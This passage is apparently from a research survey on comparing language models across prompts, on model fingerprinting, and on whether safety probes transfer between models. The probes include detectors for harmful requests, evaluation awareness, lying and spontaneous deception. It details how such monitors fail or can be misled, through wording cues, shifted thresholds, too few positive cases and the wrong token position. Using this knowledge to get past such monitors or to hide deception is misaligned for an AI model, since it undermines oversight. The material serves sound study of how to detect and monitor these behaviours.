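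A difference between models on one prompt may not recur on others. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* by using separate prompts to suggest and test each hypothesis. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and proposes a difference. A second language model tries to use that description to tell which model wrote answers to new prompts. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

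The table shows results for 135 hypotheses per comparison, each from a different topic in a collection of prompts about personality and values.

| Change to the model | Confirmed hypotheses | AUROC, new prompts on the same topic | AUROC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Ten facts edited in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Harry Potter removed from Llama 2 7B | 0 | – | – |

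The differences found after distillation generalized fairly well to other topics. After the factual edits, some of which concerned places such as Albania's capital, the model began making unrelated remarks about Albania and the Soviet Union. In the Harry Potter case, no differences were confirmed, which suggests that the method does not simply invent them. But the two models did not behave identically. When prompts asked them to complete passages about people and other subjects, Pope and colleagues confirmed an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses, mostly describing vaguer or less accurate answers.

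Evidence for a stable trait has to show that the trait persists across new prompts of the same type and across changes in wording and setting. A trait attributed to a developer should also appear in several of its models. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, looked for such traits by giving the same short conversations to models released over four years. In one conversation, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and in another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note.

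Whether a model gave in depended mainly on its age. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But how a model responded depended more on its developer. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feelings, warned about consequences and offered an alternative. Google's models referred to their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. These patterns appeared across several models and release dates, so they are better evidence of a developer's style than disagreement on a single prompt.

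*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) made a broader comparison of how 32 models from six families answered the same 10,000 prompts, and models from the same family clustered together. Such regularities make it possible to identify an unnamed model from its answers, which is called fingerprinting. But the distances between families have shrunk over time, so prompts that separated older models may be less useful for newer ones.

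Small changes in wording can reverse an apparent trait. Parikh asked models to choose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and sometimes suggested one of them followed by "right?" The most recent Claude model chose the suggested option 32 percentage points less often than when the question was neutral, which looks like resistance to flattery. But when "maybe?" replaced "right?", all 45 models chose the suggested option more often than when the question was neutral, by an average of about 20 points. "Maybe?" makes the suggestion more tentative, which may explain part of the difference.

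The software a model runs in can also affect its behavior. Parikh gave coding agents instructions based on claims that the project's own documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool, and in all six in another tool, OpenCode. Six replies per tool are too few to measure the size of this effect, but a test in one tool could be misleading about how the model behaves in another.

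## Do prompts chosen on some models still work on others?

Prompts chosen to tell one set of models apart can also distinguish models that were not used to choose them. In the clearest test, eight such prompts identified ten new models about 82% of the time. There is much less evidence about prompts chosen because a model failed on them or behaved in a particular way, but it suggests that they carry over unevenly.

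### Prompts chosen to identify a model

Fingerprinting, or identifying a model from its answers, can show which model runs behind an app that does not name it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, identified the exact version of a model from its answers to eight prompts. They wanted prompts that different models answer differently, but that one model answers in much the same way whatever its settings and instructions. If d is the distance between two answers to a prompt, the prompt should have a high value of the first average and a low value of the second:

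difference between models = average d(model A's answer, model B's answer)

variation within a model = average d(answer in one set-up, same model's answer in another)

Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate prompts and repeatedly added the one that most improved their ability to identify 42 models. The final eight include a question about the model's data cutoff date, a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish, and a dangerous request that most models refuse. A small neural network turns the eight answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and the tool names the known model with the most similar signature. The tool was right 91% of the time on the original 42 models.

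They then tested the tool on ten models that they had not used to choose the prompts or train the network. The tool needs some answers from a new model to store its signature, but the prompts and the network stayed the same. It identified the right version 81.7% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Five of the ten had no relatives among the original 42, and accuracy on those five was 82.0%.

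Pasquini and colleagues also left each of the 42 models out of the network's training in turn, but kept the prompts those models had helped to choose. Accuracy was 81.3%, almost the same as for the ten models that were used neither to train the network nor to choose the prompts. The drop from 91% therefore seems to come from testing the network on models it wasn't trained on, and whether a model had helped to choose the prompts seems to have made little difference. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models.

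In *Hide and Seek*, Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar (2024) had a language model write the prompts. One copy of Qwen2-72B, the auditor, writes a prompt for a set of models, two of which are identical or from the same family. A second copy, the detective, reads the answers and tries to identify that pair. After receiving feedback on whether the detective was right, the auditor writes another prompt. This continues for up to ten rounds, and the first three do not count towards the score.

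The detective was right 72% of the time, but that score came from the same Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi models on which the auditor refined its prompts. The auditor also kept changing the prompts, so the result supports a procedure for finding prompts more than any fixed set that a team could reuse on other models. The procedure failed on a pair of Phi-2 models, which the detective never picked out in five trials. These models were small and had trouble following the auditor's instructions.

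Simple prompts can be enough to identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used ten tasks with one-word answers, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour. Each model did every task in four languages, usually 30 times. The answers were far from random. On the number task, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

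To compare two models on a task, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each answer from the two models, and m is the average of p and q, then

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when two models give the same answers in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no answers in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, it is 0.31. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers, and 0.489 between the answers of different models.

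Bruckner settled the design using 14 models, then ran it on 165, at least 151 of which were new. For 59.5% of the models, the other model with the most similar answers came from the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The answers can also show whether a service is running the model it advertises. Bruckner's test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones, at a threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal. Heavy retraining can hide a model's origins, though. A model that Nvidia made from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

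Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested the reverse case, with the same models and new prompts. They used 799 general prompts that were not chosen to identify models. They trained a classifier on eight models' answers to three collections of prompts, then tested it on the same models' answers to a fourth. Average accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

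Accuracy depended heavily on the task. In one of the collections, the classifier was right for 95% of answers that argued a point or gave advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. It was right for only 39% of answers that combined information from sources and 36% of rewritten texts. Modarres and colleagues suggest that these last two tasks determine so much of the content that they leave little room for a model's habits.

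### Identity is not behaviour

A prompt can identify a model without revealing anything about its safety. For example, two models may both refuse a dangerous request, one with "I cannot provide" and the other with "I'm not able to fulfill". That difference in wording can be enough to tell them apart.

Pasquini and colleagues' prompts rely heavily on answers that name a model or its maker, or that contain a typical refusal phrase. When the researchers replaced all such answers, accuracy fell by more than half. Even a wrong name can help identify a model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, which helped to distinguish it from the larger Phi-3 models, because those correctly gave theirs as Phi.

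Word choice also explains much of Modarres and colleagues' result. When the classifier was trained and tested on a mixture of all four collections, it was right 80.1% of the time using only words, two-word phrases and short strings of characters. Adding measures of layout, grammar and meaning raised this to 81.4%. Some of the signal survives rewriting, since accuracy was still 55.9% after they had another model paraphrase the answers and then removed the formatting, the punctuation and the words at each end.

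Success at fingerprinting is therefore weak evidence that other kinds of prompt will carry over. Any consistent difference is enough to identify a model, and a new model is likely to have some. A prompt meant to bring out flattery is less likely to carry over, because it works only if the new model responds with flattery.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants, from ones that some model had got wrong. They looked for questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

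Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every family of questions. So the original failures did not carry over to these models as stable failures on a whole family. But when the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

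Differences among the other models were much larger. Kelly and colleagues show results for twelve models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but the share solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. So the questions still distinguish between models, mainly by how often each one fails. These differences may reflect the models' general reliability more than anything special about the questions. Testing the models on equally simple questions that no model had failed would help to distinguish between these explanations.

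Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these tasks than on text. Models may therefore share a type of weakness even when they don't fail the same questions.

*CogGym* (2026) gives more direct evidence that two models can share failures. It compares models' judgments with people's on tasks from published experiments about human cognition. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well on the same experiments and badly on the same ones. The exceptions were experiments where one model matched people well and the other was close to chance. Sadeghi and Becker's trivia questions also produced overlapping but far from identical failures in three models.

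Shared difficulty can make failures carry over even if the prompts reveal nothing particular to the model they came from. In an invented example, models A and B each fail 60% of the time on a hard tenth of the questions and 2% of the time on the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. Suppose a team tries every question once on A and keeps the ones that A gets wrong. About 77% of these are hard questions (6 of every 7.8), so B fails on

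0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 2% ≈ 47%

of them. That is six times B's normal rate, although A and B have no weakness in common beyond finding the same questions hard. If B instead found a different and unrelated tenth of the questions hard, its failure rate on the chosen ones would be the usual 7.8%.

Prompts chosen because models fail them also go out of date. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, assembled 2,500 expert-level questions, rejecting any that the models they tried could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best score rose from 8.3% at launch to 48.4% by February 2026. The filter kept the first scores low. Later models were also more capable, so the rise does not show how other models of the same ability as those used in the filter would have scored.

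Leading models also made significant progress on the easier exam within six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026). Google invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Prompts found by searching for a behaviour

Researchers can also start with a behaviour, such as inventing a source, and search for prompts that bring it out. An investigator agent is a language model that does this searching. It writes a prompt, sees how the model under study responds, and uses the result to write a better one. Researchers can also train the investigator by rewarding prompts that work. If they want the model to produce a particular text, a natural reward is

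score = log p(text | prompt)

where p is the probability that the model under study gives to the text after reading the prompt. Because the score comes from one model, the search may settle on prompts that exploit that model's quirks.

A team could reuse either the prompts or the investigator that finds them, which can search again on the new model. Success after a fresh search does not show that the old prompts would have worked, just as a refitted probe's success does not show that the original probe would have worked. In their audits of models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues tested an investigator that searched again on each model, not a fixed set of prompts.

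An appendix to *BLOOM-WILT* (August 2026) reports that other models assigned low probability to outputs elicited from one model. This tests whether responses carry over, not whether prompts do. Suppose a prompt leads Llama to invent a court case called Harlan v. Pike. Qwen is very unlikely to produce that name, but the prompt would still carry over if it led Qwen to invent a different case.

Small differences between models can also make a long response look very improbable. If Llama gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5 and Qwen gives each a probability of 0.4, the whole answer is about 5 billion times less probable under Qwen, or (0.5/0.4)¹⁰⁰. The two models' perplexities on the answer differ much less, at 2 and 2.5. To find out whether the prompt works on Qwen, a team has to run it on Qwen and check Qwen's own answers for the behaviour.

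The same wording can have opposite effects on different models. In a June 2026 stress test on medical questions, the same emotional wording raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A team that studied only one of these models could predict the wrong direction for another. Averaging the models' scores could also hide the effect, since a 6-point rise on one model and a 6-point fall on another would average to zero.

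Prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards sometimes work on other models too, but unevenly.

### The test that would settle it

The evidence on behaviour is limited, because none of these results isolates what happens when a prompt found on one model family is used on others. Pasquini and colleagues come closest, with fixed prompts and ten new models, but they tested only whether the prompts could identify the models. Ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a film, also identified the original 42 models well, though it took more of these instructions than of their own prompts. They did not report the same comparison for the ten new models.

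To test this directly, researchers would find prompts on one family and run them unchanged on several families not used in the search. They would also run control prompts that the search did not select but that resemble the chosen ones in topic, length, tone and difficulty. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for prompts found on Llama that are meant to make a model flatter the user.

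| Model | Flattery on chosen prompts | Flattery on controls | Difference | Share of Llama's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (new answers) | 60% | 10% | 50 points | – |
| Mistral | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 80% |
| Qwen | 35% | 25% | 10 points | 20% |
| Gemma | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 4% |

Without the controls, the prompts would seem to keep more than half of their effect on Qwen (35%, against 60% on Llama). The controls show that Qwen flatters users fairly often anyway and that the chosen prompts add little. The comparison needs new answers from Llama because the answers that got a prompt selected may have been partly luck.

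Prompts chosen to expose differences between models need a slightly different test. If a team chose prompts because Llama's and Qwen's answers to them differ, it would test whether Gemma's and Mistral's answers also differ more on those prompts than on the controls. The dilemmas that Zhang and colleagues selected using twelve models would suit this test well, since the requests they did not select could serve as controls.

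Good controls can be hard to find. *The Quine Test* (2026) describes a set of 110 two-way choices, such as whether a headline should use a round figure or the exact one. The researchers fixed the selection rule before looking at the data. They kept questions that models answered in the required form and answered the same way when the options were swapped, and favoured those on which models disagreed most. They also wanted questions of taste as controls, because they expected models not to differ on these, but most failed the check for stable answers and only two made the final set. Controls have to pass the same checks as the chosen prompts, or a difference between the two sets may only reflect how consistently models answer them.

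The number of families tested matters more than the number of prompts. Testing a thousand prompts on Qwen alone would give a precise estimate for Qwen, but the team still wouldn't know how well the prompts work on Gemma. In the invented results, the share of prompts that carry over ranges from 4% to 80%, so a team that tested only one new family could have concluded that almost none carry over or that most do.

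## What can make a detector seem to transfer, or seem to fail, when it has not?

A detector can seem to transfer when the wording of the test texts reveals the answer, or seem to fail when the test on the new model is faulty. Researchers can catch most of these errors by comparing the detector with a classifier given only the text and with a probe trained on the new model.

### Wording that gives away the label

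Researchers usually show both models the same texts. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test set contains the word "bomb" and no harmless prompt does. Any language model represents the words it has just processed, so a probe that just detects "bomb" will work on the first model, and a translated or refitted version will probably work on the second. The AUROC would be high on both even if neither model represented harm.

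Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the words of the same texts with the same labels. A common method, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts.

On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos found that the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes on the four base models. Tsatsos then applied the same probes and classifier to OR-Bench, another group's set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The classifier scored 0.640.

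| Base model | Probe's AUROC on OR-Bench | Lead over text only | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. When Tsatsos used these instructions as the harmless class, AUROC rose to at least 0.944 on every model. The probes therefore partly detect alarming language, and that ability is probably part of what survived distillation in Tsatsos's main experiment.

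In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect malicious prompts on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but a classifier based on word counts was usually more than 95% accurate too.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets.

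*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 for five probes on a broad set of harmful and harmless prompts. On 70 pairs of similar prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt, their AUROCs were 0.701 to 0.860.

A high text-only baseline also changes how to interpret the share of performance a probe keeps after transfer. In a hypothetical case, a text-only classifier scores 0.85, the target model's own probe 0.95, and the transferred probe 0.90. The transferred probe keeps 89% of the own probe's performance above chance, but only half of its performance above the text-only classifier.

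When each model writes its own answers, a text-only baseline can score higher on one model than on another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier detected flattering answers with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma and 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama. The probes beat this classifier by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. Much of the difference between the two models' probe scores comes from how obvious the flattery is in their answers, so comparing only the probes could make Gemma seem to represent flattery more clearly.

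When a text-only classifier matches a probe on a dataset, the probe may still be using more than the words, but its score on that dataset cannot show whether it is. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined seven public benchmarks for detecting violations of written rules. On four of them, a classifier that used only word counts and never saw the rule did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a detector was applying the rule.

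A detector that responds to wording may be good enough for a team that only wants to catch harmful requests. But that team could run the text classifier on every model's inputs instead of transferring a probe.

### Prompts that look like tests

Evaluation-awareness probes have a similar problem, because tests are often multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests rarely are.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's layout from its purpose. The first contains benchmark questions from standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The second contains ordinary requests, taken from real users' opening messages and matched to the benchmark questions in length. For the third, a language model rewrote some of these requests as benchmark questions. The fourth contains opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset, as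 examples of casual prompts used in evaluation.

The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe, applied to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, classified prompts as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
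| Casual evaluation prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe's classifications followed the layout almost perfectly, and results were similar at the other layers. Tone did not explain this, because the probe still classified almost all user requests as ordinary when they were rewritten in an academic style with the same layout.

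The second probe's scores are less informative than they appear, because an opening line from a dialogue contains little to indicate a test, and the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual's style instead. The result still shows that varied training data can greatly reduce a probe's dependence on layout. A stronger check would use evaluation prompts from datasets not used to train the probe.

### Rift: a lie detector across three families

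*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a lie-detection probe transfers between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B with an average AUROC of 0.933. The six transfers scored from 0.87 to 0.98. The probe is trained on one model's honest and false answers about 24 facts, then applied to another model. The method describes each activation by its similarity to 48 neutral anchor prompts.

Nyoma got honest answers by asking the model short, direct questions, and lies by telling it that it was playing a fiction game in which the fact was wrong. A probe could separate the lies from the honest answers by detecting the game's instructions, whether or not the model represents lying. Searching the prompts for the word "fiction" might have worked as well, but Nyoma does not report a text-only baseline.

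Permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the labels, showed that all six results were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests do not address this problem, because the instructions really do differ between the two sets.

Nyoma replies with a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other averaged 0.821 when the model family also changed and 0.873 when it stayed the same. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the probes recognise one fixed template.

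But both methods involve a game and an instruction to mislead, and the probes may detect either one rather than deception. Kumar's deception probes also responded to the instruction, even when the model did not follow it. Kumar argues that a definitive test needs natural deception with no such instruction.

A probe can also seem to transfer because it detects that the lie prompts are longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. But transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, and the score from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma cannot tell whether the original probe relied on length or the padding spoiled the test.

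In steering tests, adding the lie direction to Qwen's activations produced no plausible lies about eight facts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. This is consistent with the direction mainly representing the game, but steering can fail for other reasons. Rift therefore shows that something about prompts that ask for lies transfers between small models, but leaves open whether that something is the lying itself.

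### Small losses in AUROC, large losses in recall

Even without misleading cues, a small loss in AUROC can hide a larger loss in recall, as it did for Duan's probes for harmful requests. The table gives the median results for all four kinds of probe across the model updates.

| Probe | AUROC before update | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
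|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 |

If scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is

recall = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For harmful requests, an AUROC of 0.946 corresponds to a d′ of 2.27 and a recall of 48%. Lowering the AUROC by 0.024 reduces d′ to 2.00 and recall to 37%. The expected loss is about 0.10, as Duan found. The two measures therefore describe the same damage, but recall changes much faster in this range.

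The same formula may explain why probes for personal information lost less recall at a 1% false-positive rate than at 5%. With an AUROC of 0.848, such a probe would catch only about 19% of cases at the 1% rate even before the update, so its recall there could fall by at most about 19 percentage points.

A cautious threshold can also lower recall. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.943 on new kinds of request caught 71% of positive cases at a threshold meant to allow up to 5% false positives. The actual false-positive rate was 2.1%, so a less cautious threshold would have caught more positive cases.

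### Why an old threshold can misfire

Shire and Kim's tests showed that a probe's scores can shift relative to the old threshold without changing how the probe ranks prompts. The probe's average score on harmless prompts is w · m + b, where m is the average activation for those prompts. If m differs between the models along the direction w, all the scores shift. If the target model's activations vary more along w, the scores spread out.

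Translation can also change the scale of the scores. A least-squares map predicts the source probe's scores from the target's activations, and its predictions vary less than the scores themselves. If the map explains 64% of the variance in the scores, the predictions have √0.64, or 80%, of the original standard deviation. Suppose the scores are centred on zero and the old threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above zero, where it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The same threshold is now 2.33 / 0.8 = 2.91 standard deviations above zero, so it flags only about 0.2% of harmless prompts and would also miss more harmful ones.

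In Tsatsos's results, for example, probes moved to the distilled models flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming at the default threshold, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. AUROC on the same dataset changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

Changing the prompts can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Sadhu and colleagues found that, at a setting meant to catch 95% of cases, using one fixed threshold for different kinds of text raised the false-positive rate to as much as 77% to 94%. If a team changes the model and the data at the same time, it cannot tell from the number of alarms which change was responsible.

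This also makes some reported failures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on two unfamiliar sets of malicious prompts, and the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. The threshold was fixed, so some of the loss may come from shifted scores. In the matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*, ranking became worse and scores also shifted, with the old threshold flagging 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless prompts.

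### A handful of positive cases

The newer models that Bakker and Louizos tested gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. Each test set had 200 prompts, so each AUROC for these models was computed with only about 2 to 10 positive cases.

With two unsafe answers, the AUROC is the share of safe answers that each one outscores, averaged over the two. If both outscore 95% of the safe answers, the AUROC is 0.95, but if one outscores only 55%, it drops to 0.75.

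For a useless detector tested on P positive and N negative cases, the typical distance of the AUROC from 0.5 is

√((P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N))

| Unsafe answers out of 200 | Typical distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

With two unsafe answers, a useless detector could therefore easily score 0.7, and a good one could look mediocre. Recall is just as unstable, because with four unsafe answers it can change only in steps of 25 percentage points.

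For GPT-OSS-20B, 1.5% of the answers were unsafe, or three in each test set. The transferred probe's AUROC averaged 0.575 over three random splits of the data, with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe could have been useless or moderately good. A probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.852, which suggests that some of the loss is real, but it was tested on equally few cases. For OLMo-3-7B, one of the three test sets contained no unsafe answers, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

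Bakker and Louizos had tried to avoid this by favouring prompts to which Qwen3-4B had given unsafe answers. But the other models mostly answered these prompts safely, and when Qwen3-4B answered them again, only 4.5% of its new answers were unsafe. A team may have to collect far more prompts, or choose prompts that draw unsafe answers from the target model.

### Wrong labels and wrong positions

Labels can make a working detector look poor if they describe another model's answers. Suppose a team labels prompts by whether Llama answered them unsafely, then uses those labels to test a detector on Qwen. Let a be the share of prompts labelled unsafe on which Qwen's own answer is unsafe, and let b be the same share among prompts labelled safe. If the detector's true AUROC on Qwen is A, and the wrong labels are otherwise unrelated to its scores, the measured value is

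measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (A − 0.5)

If Qwen answers unsafely on 40% of the first group and 5% of the second, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to score only 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.66. The wrong labels can also make a poor detector look good. A probe that only recognises the prompts Llama answers unsafely would do well in this test, even if it detected nothing about Qwen's answers.

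Labels can be wrong even when they come from the right model. An early version of Bakker and Louizos's safety test gave weak results, so they tried asking each model whether its answer was safe, hoping this would make the information easier to detect. They later found that a length limit had cut off many of the answers. The safety model may have been labelling features of unfinished text that the monitored model's activations only weakly reflected. For the final experiment they raised the limit to 800 tokens, and the probes worked much better. They consider the cut-off answers a likely cause of the weak results but did not test this separately.

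A probe can also fail because it reads activations from the wrong place. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares models told to deceive with models that deceive without being told. At the last token of the prompt, probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored 0.530, close to chance. But a probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.893 on the responses in the spontaneous cases. An instruction to deceive is in the prompt, whereas spontaneous deception may become detectable only once the answer has begun. A team that tested only at the end of the prompt would wrongly conclude that the probe does not transfer.

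A probe's position can also change how large a loss appears. In 12 of Duan's tests, AUROC fell by 0.030 after an update for probes on the prompt and by 0.082 for probes on the response. Wang and colleagues' probes, however, did badly on unfamiliar malicious prompts whether they were placed at the first, middle or last layer.

### Controls that separate the explanations

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for the text-only baseline, which is to report how far the probe exceeds the best of several baselines, because a single weak one would make the probe look better than it is. The baselines include always guessing the more common class, a classifier based on words, and one based on features such as length and the number of capitalised words.

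Matched prompts are a stronger control because they change only what should matter. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a safety test that its developers rejected after a word-based classifier and a probe both solved it. More examples of the same kind would not have helped. In a later test, the developers kept the requested action the same and changed only whether the user was authorised to request it.

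Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test with written rules. They removed the rule from each case or swapped it for another, and the detectors' accuracy hardly changed. One detector correctly identified the relevant clause at least 91% of the time, yet replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct barely changed its verdict. Such a detector could seem to transfer to any model without applying the rule.

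Two more controls guard against a lucky choice of layer or direction. *Why2Speak* (2026) selects the layer using only training data. Sadhu and colleagues also put random directions through the same selection process as their probe. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the random directions averaged 0.557 and the probe averaged 0.728, so the probe had detected a real signal. But a word-based classifier also averaged 0.728.

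The most useful comparison for a detector tested on a new model is a probe trained on that model and tested on the same cases.

| Result on the new model | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe works, but so does a text-only classifier | Wording may give away the label | Matched prompts |
| AUROC holds, but the number of false alarms changes | The scores have shifted | Harmless prompts run on the new model, to set a new threshold |
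| Transferred probe fails, but the model's own probe works | The information is there, but the old rule does not detect it | A new map or a refitted probe |
| Both probes fail | Wrong labels, wrong position, or no usable information | Labels for the model's own answers, then other layers and tokens |
| Results vary widely between test sets | Too few positive cases | More positive cases |

Training a probe on the new model requires labels, and transfer was meant to avoid the need for them. A team can still check a transferred probe with a smaller labelled sample. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, a useless detector's AUROC would typically fall within about 0.06 of 0.5, so a sample of this size is enough to detect a complete failure but not a modest drop in performance.

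## What can make prompts seem to reveal differences that are not there?

Two models that behave identically can seem to differ on a prompt, most often because researchers searched a large collection of prompts and kept the most striking results. A real gap in the scores may also come from the judge, the software around a model, or one model recognising the test more often than the other. When several models give the same result, that may be little more evidence than a result from one model, because models share training data and mistakes.

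### Keeping the most extreme prompts

Suppose a team searches 10,000 prompts for ones that lead one of two models to flatter the user and the other not to. The team doesn't know that the models are identical and that each flatters the user half the time, whatever the prompt. It collects five answers from each model for each prompt. The chance that model A flatters all five times and model B never does is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the opposite result is equally likely. About 20 prompts (10,000 × 2/1,024) will therefore show a perfect split by luck, and another 195 or so will show a gap of four answers out of five.

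A significance test on a single prompt does not protect the team from mistaking chance for a real difference. If one model gives an answer five times out of five and the other gives it zero times out of five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008. That looks convincing for a prompt chosen in advance, but it means little for a prompt picked from 10,000 because it had the largest split. Zhang and colleagues searched for divisive dilemmas using only one answer per model. With that method, the two identical models would differ on about half the prompts.

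If the observed gap is partly luck, the true gap is probably smaller. A standard estimate is

expected true difference = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true difference between the models across all the prompts searched, and σ² is the variance of the sampling error in the observed difference. If each model shows the behaviour about half the time and gives n answers, σ² is about 2 × 0.25/n, or 0.5/n. The table shows what an observed gap of 0.6 implies when τ is 0.1.

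| Answers per model | σ² | Share of the gap that is probably real | Expected true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 29% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 67% | 0.40 |

A team can estimate τ if it keeps the results for the whole collection, not only for the winners. The variance of the observed gaps is τ² + σ², so if that variance is 0.11 and σ² is 0.1, τ² is 0.01.

The formula assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the sampling errors are bell-shaped, independent and equally large on every prompt. The first assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose that on 1% of prompts one model always flatters and the other never does, while on the rest both flatter half the time. The average squared difference is 0.01 × 1², so τ is again 0.1, and the formula gives an expected true difference of only 0.09 for a split of five to nothing. But about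 100 of the 10,000 prompts would show that split because the models really differ, and only about 19 by luck, so the correct figure is 0.84.

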